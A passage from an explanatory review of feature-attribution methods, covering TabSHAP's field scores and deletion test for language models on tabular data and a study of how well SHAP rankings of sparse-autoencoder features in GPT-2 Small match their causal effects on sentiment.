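TabSHAP runs the model on up to 800 different sets of fields and measures how closely each set reproduces the original class probabilities. A field's score is the average similarity for sets that include it minus the average for sets that don't. This resembles a Shapley value but doesn't use Shapley's weights.

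For the deletion test, Chaudhary and colleagues removed up to ten fields in ranked order from income records (14 fields) and heart disease records (13 fields). They report that the probability of the original class fell faster with TabSHAP's order than with a random order or one from XGBoost, a program that builds boosted decision trees. Both are weak baselines because neither uses the language model. Leave-one-out, which also removes whole fields, would have been a harder comparison.

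The test also doesn't quite match the score. TabSHAP scores a field highly if removing it changes the class probabilities, even if the field had made the model less confident in its answer. Deleting such a field early would raise the curve.

TabSHAP always gives the lowest-ranked field a score of zero, however much that field affects the prediction, because it subtracts the lowest score from every score before scaling them to add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

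### Features inside the model

Researchers also use attribution methods to rank features inside a language model. A high score then identifies a pattern of activity in the network rather than a word or passage in the input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested such rankings on GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment.

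They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One was linear and the other was a neural network. They used SHAP to score the features for each probe. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

For the linear probe, SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the measured effects and −0.054 with their direction. For the other probe, the correlations were 0.279 and −0.157. Neither correlation with direction was statistically significant. SHAP scores therefore weakly indicated which features had large effects but did not reliably indicate the direction of those effects.

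The low correlations don't show that SHAP was wrong about the probe, because the experiment changed GPT-2 and not the probe. A feature can help a probe recognise positive sentences without making GPT-2 more likely to produce positive words.

The way the scores were averaged probably explains much of the direction result. For the linear probe, a feature's overall score is its weight times the difference between its average activity in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference is largely due to chance. If a feature has a weight of +2 and averages 0.50 in the test sentences and 0.52 in the background sentences, it scores −0.04, even though more activity makes the probe more likely to predict a positive review. The probe's weights, which keep their signs, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects. SHAP scores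 for individual sentences also did better on direction than the averaged scores.

The rank correlations between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input were 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural-network probe, higher than any of the three methods' correlations with the effects on GPT-2.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. When they deleted the sentence's only sentiment word, it did so only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each changing too little to stand out.
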